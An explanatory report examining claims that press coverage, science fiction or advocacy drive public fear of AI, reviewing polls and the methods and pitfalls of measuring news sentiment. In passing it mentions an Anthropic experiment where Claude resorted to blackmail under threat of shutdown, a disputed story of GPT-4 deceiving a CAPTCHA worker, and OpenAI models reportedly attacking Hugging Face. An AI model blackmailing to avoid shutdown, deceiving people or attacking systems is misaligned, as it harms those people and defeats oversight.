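# Popular claims about public opinion on AI, tested against surveys and news analysis

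## The popular claims and what would test them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that once took human thought, such as writing, recognising faces or planning a route. Interest in it grew sharply after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The American public is wary of AI. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) reports Pew Research Center polling in which 50% of Americans said AI worried them more than it excited them.

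Executives, officials, journalists and academics have all tried to explain the worry, or to explain it away. Seven claims keep coming up:

- The press is hostile to AI.
- Hostile coverage frightens people.
- Science fiction frightens people.
- Talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already does.
- Familiarity cures fear, so people who know or use AI worry less.
- People in the West fear AI because of the myths they grew up with.
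- The public worries about AI while experts do not.

The researchers Colin Garvey and Chandler Maskal coined the name "Terminator Syndrome" for the belief that a hostile press and its killer-robot imagery are to blame. The name comes from *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which a military computer network called Skynet tries to wipe out humanity.

All seven are claims of fact that evidence could disprove, but the people who make them rarely offer much evidence. These claims tend to appear in interviews, podcasts and social media posts, often to support a conclusion about something else, such as whether governments should regulate AI.

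### Who makes the claims

On 16 September 2026, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Donald Trump on technology, told a Politico event that advocacy campaigns and media coverage were driving public concern about AI. "We've seen this playbook, this fear-mongering playbook, over and over again," he said (Rozen, 2026, *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*, Reuters). Two days earlier, Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*).

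Sacks had made a fuller version of the argument on the social network X in November 2025, as described in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He argued that campaigners had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. He relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces more than $1 billion of spending on "existential risk" (the risk of human extinction or something close to it) to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given sum. As proof that the spending had changed public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. The $1 billion is a poor measure of spending on propaganda because it includes efforts to study and reduce the risk, and one of the largest donors, Open Philanthropy, also pays for technical research. The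 amount spent on persuasion also doesn't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

Others blame journalists. At a July 2025 event on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, the investor David Friedberg said that the media had created a false narrative about jobs (Fortune, 2025). Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, made a more specific complaint in his letter of 3 December 2025, *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It*. Ng (2025) objected to a report by the television programme *60 Minutes* on an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail under threat of shutdown. He wrote that skilled researchers had worked hard to corner the model, but that news reports had led many people to think the behaviour arose naturally.

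Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes a similar case. The historian Yuval Noah Harari said on two television shows and in *The New York Times* that GPT-4 had tricked a human worker into solving a CAPTCHA. The article calls the story "wildly misleading", citing transcripts from the group that ran the test.

Cases like these are the best support for the complaint about the press. They show that some prominent coverage has misled people by making AI seem too frightening, but not how common such coverage is. An expert panel convened by Stanford University's AI100 project wrote in 2021 that the media often exaggerate AI's potential at both the positive and the negative extreme, so coverage could lean either way on average, or neither. An executive's impression of the balance is also weak evidence, because people committed to one side of a dispute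 tend to see coverage as biased against them, which communication researchers call hostile media perception.

The complaint about science fiction comes in two versions. In the first, "science fiction" is mostly a dismissive name for forecasts the speaker rejects. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast in January 2026 that respected people had done damage with "a doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative", according to TechSpot. In July he urged policymakers not to act on "science fiction" and called predictions of humanity's end "complete nonsense", in an interview for Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). The second version is that films have frightened their audiences, and Ng addresses this more plainly. After visiting the Sundance Film Festival in early 2026, he predicted in *Why Hollywood Worries About AI* that Hollywood's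 dislike of AI will produce "a lot more Terminator-like movies", and added that this hurts the adoption of useful AI.

Ng's letter on trust also contains mild forms of two other claims. He calls training "a key piece of the puzzle" in winning people over, which is the familiarity claim, though he sensibly adds that the industry will need more than training. He also contrasts the AI community's optimism with the public's distrust. That contrast depends on who counts as an expert. ABC News reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both called in September 2026 for a slower pace of development, which suggests that some of the people closest to the technology are at least as worried as the public.

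The distraction claim also has supporters inside the industry. In IBM's *Modern solutions could save the day in many AI disaster films*, Phaedra Boinodiris, who leads work on trustworthy AI at IBM Consulting, worries that films leave people with the idea that "only Skynet and HAL" could do harm. (HAL is the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.) Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job loss, not the extinction that wealthy donors talk about. If he is right, extinction talk has neither crowded out the everyday worries nor created them, which would count against both Boinodiris and Sacks.

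### The experts who named *The Terminator*

Academics also make the claim about films. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars online in the summer of 2020. They chose people who had published academic work on AI and worked at a university or research organisation, in fields ranging from computing to literature. They asked which stories about AI are common, how far these differ from reality, who features in them, who tells them and which are missing.

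The scholars interviewed said that public conversation about AI went to two extremes. The hopeful stories were over-optimistic or credited AI with something like magic, while the fearful ones had it surpassing and overthrowing humanity, or threatening people's livelihoods and safety. The scholars regarded science fiction as the strongest influence on public perception, and they cited *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL. Several said that such stories draw attention away from more pressing problems. One made almost all of the claim about Western myths, tracing the fear of robots back to Talos, the metal giant of Greek legend, and adding that people in Japan do not share it.

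This study contains no data on the public, so it can't prove that *The Terminator* shapes public opinion. Chubb and colleagues say they studied what professionals believed the dominant stories to be, and they suggest that later research test those beliefs on a wider group. They also note that interviewees took the dominance of these stories for granted partly because of how the interview was set up. The interviews took place two years before ChatGPT, when few people had knowingly talked to a capable AI system.

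The experts may even have misjudged the public. Job loss was among the themes they mentioned less often when asked about common public narratives. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (May 2026) lists it first among popular worries, ahead of electricity prices, the enrichment of the wealthy and damage to the environment. The two sources are six years apart, so the public's worries may have changed.

### The argument in four premises

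The claims "people fear AI because of the films" and "people fear AI because of the press" have the same structure. Each is true only if four conditions hold.

| Premise | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| Coverage of AI, or fiction about it, is mostly negative | A count over a defined set of articles or films, with a baseline such as the share of negative stories in news on other subjects |
| People are exposed to it | Records or survey answers on what people read and watch, ideally joined to the measured content of those same outlets |
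| Exposure makes them more afraid | Experiments, or repeated interviews with the same people |
| That change accounts for the level of fear | The size of the effect, how many people it reaches, how long it lasts, and the same figures for rival causes |

Most public argument is about the top row, but a finding there does not settle the matter. Suppose researchers count ten years of articles and find most of them neutral or favourable. The explanation in its usual form then fails, because it depends on a mass of negative coverage that does not exist. The third premise, about what happens to a person who does see a frightening story, could still be true. A reader may remember one report of a machine deceiving a human for months and be unaffected by ten cheerful product announcements. Similarly, even a thoroughly hostile press would frighten nobody if its coverage did not affect readers.

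The last premise is the most demanding, and some arithmetic shows why. To a first approximation,

rise in the share of people who are afraid = share exposed × extra share made afraid among the exposed.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of adults watch a film about murderous machines in a given year, and that the film makes an extra 5 in every 100 viewers afraid. The films would then add 0.40 × 5 = 2 percentage points to the share of adults who are afraid. If half the population is worried, 48 points remain unexplained, so the popular explanation would be wrong even though the effect was real. A defender could fairly cite cultivation theory, which holds that long exposure to media portrayals gradually shifts beliefs towards what they portray. A lifetime of films might then have a much larger effect than one evening's viewing, but that is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

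Several other causes could explain the public's negative view of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei attributes it to "a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the tech industry. Altman has accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", and Ng says much the same of leading AI companies, which would make the industry's own warnings a cause. Real events could also have alarmed people. In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Fortune (2026) described "Skynet Day", a name taken from *The Terminator*, as the new shorthand for 22 July. A poll taken that week could not have separated the film's influence from alarm at the actual break-in. What people say they fear offers a rough check, since worries about electricity bills, for example, would not come from *The Terminator*.

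The remaining claims need other data. To test whether extinction talk distracts, researchers must find out whether people who hear it become less concerned about bias or jobs, not just how much of it they hear. The claim about Western myths requires evidence that countries differ in both their stories and their fears, and that the stories cause the difference in fears. *The East-West AI divide* (The Star, 2026) reports that when an AI video generator called Seedance 2.0 appeared in 2026, many in the American film industry reacted with fear and many people in China with pride. But the Americans said their jobs were becoming obsolete, which can explain their fear without Western myths. Comparing experts with the public is simpler because it doesn't involve establishing a cause. It requires asking both groups the same questions and deciding who is an expert.

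### What each kind of study can show

Pollsters can estimate how many people in a country are worried about AI at a given time by questioning a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. They can follow the trend by repeating the question. They learn much less about why people are worried, because although respondents can give reasons, few can say how an influence such as a film they saw at fifteen affected their opinions.

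In a content analysis, researchers code a defined set of texts by fixed rules to count features such as tone or topic. The counts describe the texts but don't show whether anyone read them or what readers made of them.

A panel study surveys the same people two or more times. Suppose that heavy and light viewers of dystopian films are equally worried about AI in January, but the heavy viewers are more worried by June. That is evidence that viewing increased worry, because the difference appeared after the viewing. It is not conclusive, since heavy viewers might also have been more likely to lose their jobs in the spring.

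Experiments deal with that problem by randomly assigning people to watch a frightening clip or a dull one. This makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If the groups then differ in fear by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from the clip. But participants watch something they did not choose, usually once, and often answer questions within minutes, so a clear result in the laboratory may be a poor guide to opinion a year later.

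The most common evidence for the popular claims is a correlation, in a single survey, between what people watch and how afraid they are, which is weaker evidence than any good experiment. A hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, half of whom distrust institutions in general, shows how such a correlation can mislead.

| | Viewers of dystopian films | Afraid | Non-viewers | Afraid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
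| Distrustful | 300 | 180 (60%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Trusting | 100 | 20 (20%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| Everyone | 400 | 200 (50%) | 600 | 200 (33%) |

Within each group, people who watch the films are no more likely to be afraid than those who don't. The bottom row shows half the viewers afraid, against a third of the rest, entirely because distrustful people are both more afraid and fonder of dystopias. Researchers can adjust for distrust if they measured it, but not for traits they never asked about. The influence can also run the other way, when people who are already uneasy about AI seek out films and articles that match their mood. Memory can also distort the comparison, since a worried person may recall more frightening films than a calm one who saw just as many.

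The poll gap that Sacks cited, 83% in China against 39% in the United States, is the same kind of correlation, but across two countries instead of 1,000 people. Sacks attributes the gap to propaganda money, but the figures also fit the claim that Western myths shape opinion, and Amodei's claim that there is a crisis of trust. The two countries differ in their campaign groups, stories, governments and press, so it is impossible to tell from two percentages which of these differences matters.

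## How the tone of news is measured, and how the measurement fails

Testing the claim that the press is hostile to AI requires sorting a large number of articles into hostile and not hostile. The computer scientists Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz paid crowd workers to rate newspaper text about AI, Garvey and Maskal ran an automated sentiment tool, a Dutch team used a classifier, and Piper and Pearman wrote prompts for language models. These methods measure different things and produce different errors, some large enough to create a false trend or hide a real one.

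### What "negative" can mean

Most readers would take the invented headline "AI spots deadly cancers doctors miss" as praise for AI, even though three of its six words ("deadly", "cancers" and "miss") are unpleasant.

| Property | What a coder asks | Answer for the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Is the language pleasant or unpleasant, whatever it is about? | Negative, because of "deadly", "cancers" and "miss" |
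| Stance | Does the text favour AI or oppose it? | Favourable |
| Optimism about the future | Does the text expect AI to make life better or worse? | Unclear, since it describes only the present |
| Frame | Which storyline gives the facts their meaning? | Medical progress, or perhaps machines outdoing experts |

These properties can also differ in other ways. "Today's chatbots are useless, but the next ones will cure diseases" is unfavourable to current AI but optimistic about the future. "Thieves delighted with brilliant voice-cloning AI" uses cheerful words to report something bad about AI. An editor could also headline the cancer story "Hospital replaces doctors with AI", which presents medical progress as job loss.

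People who call the press hostile to AI are talking about stance (whether an article favors or opposes AI), while many automated counts measure sentiment (whether its words are pleasant or unpleasant). The two usually agree in film reviews, because a critic who hated the film uses unpleasant words. They agree less often in AI news, because much of it is about diseases, frauds and wars that people hope AI will help with.

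### Choices made before any scoring

Most studies start with a keyword search of a news database. A search for "AI" also returns stories about Air India, which uses those letters as its airline code, so researchers could count a plane crash as bad news about AI. A search for "artificial intelligence" avoids those stories but misses articles that mention only ChatGPT or facial recognition.

*Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (Karanouh, 2023) shows how much cleaning can shrink a sample of headlines. Searching a commercial news aggregator for "AI", "Artificial Intelligence" and "ChatGPT" between November 2022 and March 2023 produced 10,902 headlines, of which 7,989 remained after Karanouh removed duplicates, cut-off headlines and headlines about other things. Karanouh had first tried Google News, but it listed at most twenty articles a day for dates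 more than two months back, which would have skewed the sample toward recent stories.

Search terms can also bias the sample. *What's the Tone?*, a study of Dutch economic news from 2015, used search terms including layoffs, unemployment and recession. Those are sensible terms for finding economic news, but they partly determine how gloomy the news looks. Adding "deepfake" to a search for AI news would have a similar effect.

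Researchers must then decide whether to score the headline or the full text. In many newsrooms a copy editor writes the headline and a reporter writes the article, so the two can differ in tone. The Dutch coders had to judge each headline before reading on, so the article could not influence them. Headlines seem better for studying what casual readers see, and full texts for studying how journalists treat the subject.

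The tone score also depends on whether whole articles or single sentences are scored. An article about cancer screening might contain thirty sentences about the disease and three about AI, so a score for the whole article would mostly reflect the wording about the disease. Scoring only the sentences that contain "AI" solves that problem but misses sentences where AI is called "the system" or "it".

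The last choice is what to count as neutral. Karanouh's program labelled 43% of the headlines positive, 38% neutral and 19% negative. Karanouh reports that 81% were positive or neutral, but it is equally accurate to say that 57% were neutral or negative. *What's the Tone?* counted headlines as neutral if they had no tone or if they mixed good and bad news, so a routine product announcement would get the same label as a headline about both a new cure and mass layoffs. *Tutorial 14*, a teaching example, counts texts with equal amounts of positive and negative language as "not negative", which lowers the negative share.

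A score of zero from a word list is not necessarily neutral. *Four best practices for measuring news sentiment using ‘off-the-shelf’ dictionaries* (Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues, 2021) points out that positive and negative words are not equally common, so researchers have to work out where the neutral point lies. Some set it at the average score of their collection. "Neutral" then means "about as negative as usual", and recalculating the average every year erases any trend from one year to the next.

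### Four ways to score a text

The oldest automated method is the word list, also called a dictionary or lexicon. A program counts the words in a text that appear on a list of pleasant words and those that appear on a list of unpleasant words. It subtracts the unpleasant count from the pleasant count and often divides the result by the number of words in the text. If the unpleasant list contains "deadly", "cancers" and "miss", the cancer headline scores −3/6, or −0.5, which would make it one of the most negative headlines in almost any collection.

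Word lists go wrong mainly because they ignore context. Chan and colleagues cite a widely used list that counts "trump" as a positive word, as in a trump card. A program using it rates "Trump is bad" as neutral and "Hillary is bad" as negative. Other lists contain words such as "war" and "attack", so they partly measure the subject of the news as well as its tone. Karanouh used VADER, a word-list program designed for social media, and it scored "Meet ChatGPT, the artificial intelligence chat bot that could take your job" as positive. This is probably because such lists tend to count "intelligence" as a positive word. If so, the technology's name makes its coverage look more positive. Karanouh relabelled the headlines containing "job" by hand and found nearly twice as many negative ones as the program had. That was one person's reading of a small and unusual group of headlines, so it doesn't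 give an error rate for the whole collection.

*The advantages of lexicon-based sentiment analysis in an age of machine learning* (van der Veen and Bleich, 2024) accepts that word lists may lose some accuracy but argues that they work across many subjects without retraining. Anyone can also look up which words produced a score, which is rarely possible with the newer methods.

To train a classifier, people label the tone of a few hundred or a few thousand articles, and a program learns which features of the text go with each label. It then labels new articles, often giving a probability with each label. Given enough labelled medical stories, it can learn that the phrase "deadly cancers" often appears in articles favourable to AI.

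Such a classifier reproduces any consistent mistakes in the examples it learned from, and it does worse on texts unlike those examples. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) mentions Perspective, a program that was built to detect toxic comments on social media and performs much worse on news. A classifier can also do worse when the meanings of words change over time. In articles from 2010, "hallucination" usually meant a symptom of illness, whereas in recent ones it often means a chatbot's false statement.

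Aspect-based classifiers come closer to measuring stance because they take a text and a named target and return the sentiment towards that target. For the cancer headline, a good one would return "positive" for AI and "negative" for doctors. It can still assign sentiment to the wrong target, as when an article praises a model and condemns the company that sells it. The target's name can also affect the score. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put 1,319 politicians' names into 450 political sentences and asked seven models for the sentiment towards the person named. The answers varied with the name even when the rest of the sentence was the same. A model might also score a sentence about "AI" differently from the same sentence about "software", but this experiment did not test that.

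The newest method is to prompt a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The researcher gives the model an article and written instructions, which can be the same codebook that human coders would use, and the model returns a label, with reasons if requested. The researcher can switch between sentiment, stance, optimism and frame by changing the instructions. The main weakness is that even small changes in their wording can change the labels. Companies also update and withdraw their models, so a researcher who repeats the study a year later may not be able to use the same one.

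### Checking the labels against people

Whatever the method, researchers should validate it by having people code a random sample of the same texts and comparing their labels with the method's. They first need to check whether the people agree with one another. The simple percentage of matching labels is misleading here because coders can often agree by chance. If two coders each pick 10% of headlines at random and call them negative, they will agree on 82% of headlines (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82).

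Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

The two careless coders disagree on 18% of headlines, the rate expected by chance, so their alpha is 0. If they disagreed on only 9%, alpha would be 1 − 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, even though they agreed on 91%. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1. By the usual convention, researchers want an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8.

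Two other measures describe a program's mistakes. Recall is the share of negative articles that the program labels negative. Precision is the share of the articles it labels negative that are actually negative. A program that labelled every article negative would have perfect recall but poor precision. Many studies combine the two into a score called F1, which is high only when both are high.

*What's the Tone?* compared five ready-made Dutch word-list tools with 22 student assistants who coded about 5,800 economic news items. The students agreed with one another reasonably well, with an alpha of 0.80 for headlines and 0.69 for full texts. The best tool's alpha against the students was only 0.25 for headlines and 0.35 for full texts, and averaging four tools barely helped. Economic news should have been an easy case, since nearly everyone agrees that rising unemployment is bad.

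Several of the Dutch tools were translations that nobody had properly checked, but scores from English word lists barely agreed with each other either. Chan and colleagues calculated 37 such scores for 2.2 million *New York Times* articles. Among the scores meant to measure positive language, the median correlation was 0.067, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Many scores mostly tracked article length. One list's positive and negative scores rose together, with a correlation of 0.85, because longer articles contain more words of both kinds.

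Tools that do poorly on single articles can do better on averages. When scores for full texts were averaged by week, the correlation between the best Dutch tool's scores and the students' rose from 0.37 to about 0.60, as some of the errors cancelled out. This is encouraging for studies of trends, though the comparison covered only 22 weeks.

Newer methods have closed most of the gap with human coders. *The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (2021), another comparison using Dutch economic headlines, found trained coders and crowd workers most accurate, machine learning next, and no word list acceptable. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models. Recent models agreed with the human coders about as often as the humans agreed with each other. The models also tended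 to disagree with each other over the same texts that people did, and clearer instructions increased agreement within both groups, which suggests that ambiguous texts and instructions cause many of the apparent errors. The three authors did the human coding themselves and deliberately didn't discuss difficult cases. Coders in an ordinary study train together and would probably agree with each other more, so the models might not match them.

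Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) found that the best cheap models matched 97–99% of the reference labels on 1,000 short posts about research, and that several could code 50,000 posts for a few dollars. The match rates overstate the models' accuracy, because the posts were artificial and Haman kept only those on which three leading models all agreed. One small model that runs on an ordinary computer got just 4% of the hardest sarcastic posts right.

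### How a decent classifier distorts a trend

Suppose a classifier catches 70% of negative articles and wrongly flags 15% of the rest. In a year when 10% of articles are truly negative, the measured share is

0.70 × 10% + 0.15 × 90% = 7% + 13.5% = 20.5%.

Later the true share triples to 30%. The measured share becomes

0.70 × 30% + 0.15 × 70% = 21% + 10.5% = 31.5%.

The classifier makes a rise of 20 percentage points in the negative share look like a rise of 11. It also reported twice the true negative share in the first year, because there were so many non-negative articles to flag by mistake. Someone relying on it would overestimate how hostile the press was and underestimate how quickly it was becoming more hostile. Collecting more articles would not help, because these errors don't average out.

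The calculation can be run backwards. Let *p* be the true negative share, *m* the measured share, *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate, meaning the share of non-negative articles wrongly flagged. Then

m = r × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (r − f) × p,

and solving for *p* gives

p = (m − f) ÷ (r − f).

For the first year this is (0.205 − 0.15) ÷ (0.70 − 0.15) = 0.10, and for the second (0.315 − 0.15) ÷ 0.55 = 0.30, which are the true shares. The formula needs the false alarm rate, which many papers don't report. Precision can't replace that rate, because precision depends on how common negative articles are. Here it rises from 34% in the first year to 67% in the second, although the classifier has not changed.

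The correction works only if the error rates are right for the articles it is applied to. In the table below, the rates differ between years and between newspapers.

| Articles | True negative share | Recall | False alarm rate | Measured negative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier year | 20% | 70% | 15% | 26% |
| Later year | 20% | 70% | 25% | 34% |
| Business newspaper | 25% | 60% | 5% | 19% |
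| Tabloid | 15% | 80% | 20% | 29% |

The tone of the news did not change between the two years, but the measured negative share rose by 8 points, perhaps because journalists began writing about AI systems that stop cyberattacks and the classifier reacted to the word "attack". Correcting both years with the earlier error rates makes the false rise larger, from 20% to 34.5%. The classifier's errors also make the tabloid appear more negative than the other newspaper when it is actually less negative. Researchers therefore need to check the classifier separately for each period and type of outlet they compare.

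Those checks need to be large. If researchers hand-code 200 random articles from the year when 10% are negative, they will have about 180 non-negative articles from which to estimate the false alarm rate, and the estimate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 20%. With a measured share of 20.5%, those two values give "corrected" shares of 17.5% and 1%. Counting the negative articles among the 200 would give a more precise estimate of 10%, plus or minus about 4 points. A classifier is more useful when a question covers more years and outlets than people can code, as long as its error rates stay stable.

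Real classifiers make such uneven errors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested the toxicity classifier Perspective on 448,000 reader comments that people had labelled. It was right 92% of the time, but was more likely to wrongly label a comment toxic if the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity. When the researchers used Perspective's labels, they found that comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, but they found no such relationship with the human labels.

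This example shows that classification errors can create patterns as well as weaken real ones. Many researchers assume that errors only weaken patterns, and so that any pattern that survives must be genuine. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that used trained classifiers and found that 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for the errors. They offer a more general correction for studies of relationships between variables, which also relies on a sample labelled by people.

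### When the choice of model decides the result

Validation is harder when a researcher can choose among dozens of models and endless prompts. Each combination makes different errors, and several may look reasonable. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this choice leads to a wrong conclusion. ("Hacking" here means getting a false result through such choices, whether by accident or on purpose.)

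The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from published social science research, including tasks on tone, stance and frames, and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "texts in group A have this label more often than texts in group B". The claim that tabloids run more negative AI stories than business newspapers has this form. For each hypothesis, they ran the same statistical test on the human labels and on the models' labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if a model's labels produced a statistically significant difference that the human labels didn't show, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

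The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time. The smallest did so about 50% of the time, little better than the roughly 53% expected from random labels. The risk varied greatly by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying frames with some models, so a model's count of how often AI news uses a "danger" storyline could be unreliable. Even when a model found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was typically far off, by 41% on average for GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the study.

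By choosing the model and prompt, a researcher could usually get the result they wanted. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one in 94% of cases. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination reversed it in 68% of cases. Chan and colleagues had found a milder version of this problem with word lists. When they tested whether the tone of the news predicted later changes in presidential approval, 9 of their 37 scores gave a significant result, and so did article length.

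The 31% figure probably overstates the danger for a careful study today. Baumann and colleagues count a conclusion as wrong whenever it and the human result fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Many of the errors involve differences close to that threshold, where a second set of human labels might also have given a different result. The models they tested are also old. Nakamura and colleagues tested much newer ones and found them about as consistent with people as people are with each other, but didn't repeat the hypothesis tests. High accuracy doesn't guarantee correct conclusions, because on one task Baumann and colleagues found an F1 of 0.93 alongside wrong conclusions half the time.

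Adding examples or detail to prompts made almost no difference to the average risk, although rewording a prompt could still flip an individual result. Human labels helped more. When researchers used just 100 human labels and no model, the false positive rate fell to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without correcting for errors. Statistical corrections also reduced false positives, but researchers then missed many more real differences. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers choose their models and prompts before seeing the results, and report the results for every combination.

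## Was the press hostile to AI before ChatGPT?

Most studies of how the press covered AI before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 found more favourable coverage than unfavourable. The studies vary a lot in quality. In some, people read and judged passages about AI, while in others, programs scored the language of whole articles. Nearly all cover a few prestigious newspapers, so the evidence against the claim that the press was hostile is good for some outlets and years but weak for the rest.

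### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) started with more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to May 2016. They kept every paragraph that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left just over 8,000. They chose paragraphs as a middle ground between single sentences and whole articles. Workers reading a whole article would too often miss the relevant passage.

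Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, separately rated each paragraph. They used five-point scales for how closely it related to AI and how pessimistic or optimistic it was about AI's future. They also ticked any specific hopes or concerns it expressed, such as better healthcare or humans losing control of AI. The researchers dropped paragraphs that had little to do with AI, averaged the ratings and sorted the articles by year.

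Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The newspaper wrote far more about AI after 2009, and the numbers of optimistic and pessimistic articles both rose. This is strong evidence that at least one influential newspaper was not generally hostile to AI, because the workers judged attitudes to AI rather than the pleasantness of the words.

The ratio does not show how strongly the articles leaned. An article counted as optimistic if its average was above the midpoint of the scale, so a mildly positive report about a robot vacuum cleaner counted as much as a long warning about autonomous weapons. Optimism also included excitement about technical progress, so a report celebrating a computer's victory over a chess champion could count as optimistic even if some readers found the victory unsettling.

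The workers also agreed only 70% of the time on whether a paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic, compared with 97% on whether it was about AI. If two workers each called five of every seven paragraphs optimistic and the rest pessimistic, they would agree on 59% by chance alone. On that rough assumption, 70% agreement gives a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.3, well under the usual minimum of 0.667. But careless rating can't easily explain the optimistic majority, because workers who guessed at random would have produced about as many pessimistic labels as optimistic ones, which would have hidden such a majority.

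### More optimism and more fear of losing control

The same study contains the best early evidence for the view that AI coverage was becoming more frightening. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the years before 2016. Worries about jobs also rose sharply, and the hope that AI would make work easier became less common. But hopes for AI in healthcare and education grew over the same period.

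Press coverage can stay mostly optimistic even as one fear becomes much more common in it. If loss of control came up in 2% of AI articles in the 1980s and 6% in the 2010s (invented figures), the share would have tripled, but 94% of articles would still not mention it. A reader who noticed the increase would be wrong to conclude that stories about runaway machines were typical.

Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present in a paragraph if at least one of the three workers ticked it. They tested this rule on one concern, military uses of AI, by checking every paragraph where a worker had ticked it.

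| Workers who had to tick the concern | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 81% | 100% |
| At least two | 100% | 59% |
| All three | 100% | 18% |

The recall in the top row is 100% by construction, because the researchers never looked for military paragraphs that all three workers had missed. They acknowledge that their figures overstate true recall. The precision means that about one in five of the military mentions was a mistake. If workers made similar mistakes about loss of control, the one-vote rule inflated the number of mentions. Even so, it probably did not create the rise, because steady error rates make a trend look smaller.

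A more serious problem is that the researchers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so the figure for the 1980s is probably based on a handful of articles. They found a similar rise on Reddit, using a classifier trained on the newspaper paragraphs. That check covered only 2010 to 2015, so it supports the recent increase but not the comparison with the 1980s.

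One concern on the list was that AI was making too little progress. This concern peaked in 1988, when companies were failing to deliver machines that could recognise objects or reason like people. Articles complaining that AI does not work are unfavourable to AI, but they give readers no reason to fear dangerous machines.

### Scoring six decades of news by machine

*Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence* (Garvey and Maskal, 2020) tested the claim that the press is hostile to AI. Garvey and Maskal ran news from 1956 to 2018 through Google's commercial sentiment analysis tool and concluded that the evidence did not support the claim. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) summarises their result as mostly positive coverage, from sources including *The New York Times*, the Associated Press, Reuters and CNBC. Garvey and Maskal called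 the belief in a hostile press "Terminator Syndrome" and thought it was harmful, because AI scientists who blame the media for public concern may avoid talking to journalists and the public.

The conclusion is probably right, but the method is a poor way to reach it. *Announcing the Global Entity Graph (GEG) Neural Sentiment Dataset* reports that GDELT, a project that monitors news around the world, ran the same Google service on more than 103 million articles. The service gave each article a score for how positive or negative its language was and a magnitude for how much emotion it contained. Both measure the sentiment of the whole article, not its stance towards AI.

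Fast and Horvitz had already warned that "traditional sentiment analysis does not capture optimism versus pessimism", so they paid people to read the paragraphs. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) also objects that such tools are black boxes, citing Garvey and Maskal as an example. This makes it hard to say what a score means or to examine what produced it.

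The tool's errors could have pushed the result either way, because grim subjects make AI news look more hostile than it is and the cheerful words used in product launches make it look friendlier. Telling which error was larger would require a sample of the same articles labelled by people for their stance on AI. The agreement with Fast and Horvitz is reassuring, but the two studies are not fully independent because both used *The New York Times*.

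Garvey's doctoral thesis, *Averting a.i. catastrophe* (2019), argued that AI as currently practised endangers most people, and that AI scientists had wrongly dismissed public concern as the irrational fear of people misled by the media. Garvey's finding that the press was not negative helps that argument, because it makes the risks themselves a better explanation for the concern than media coverage.

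### Other newspapers, and news in general

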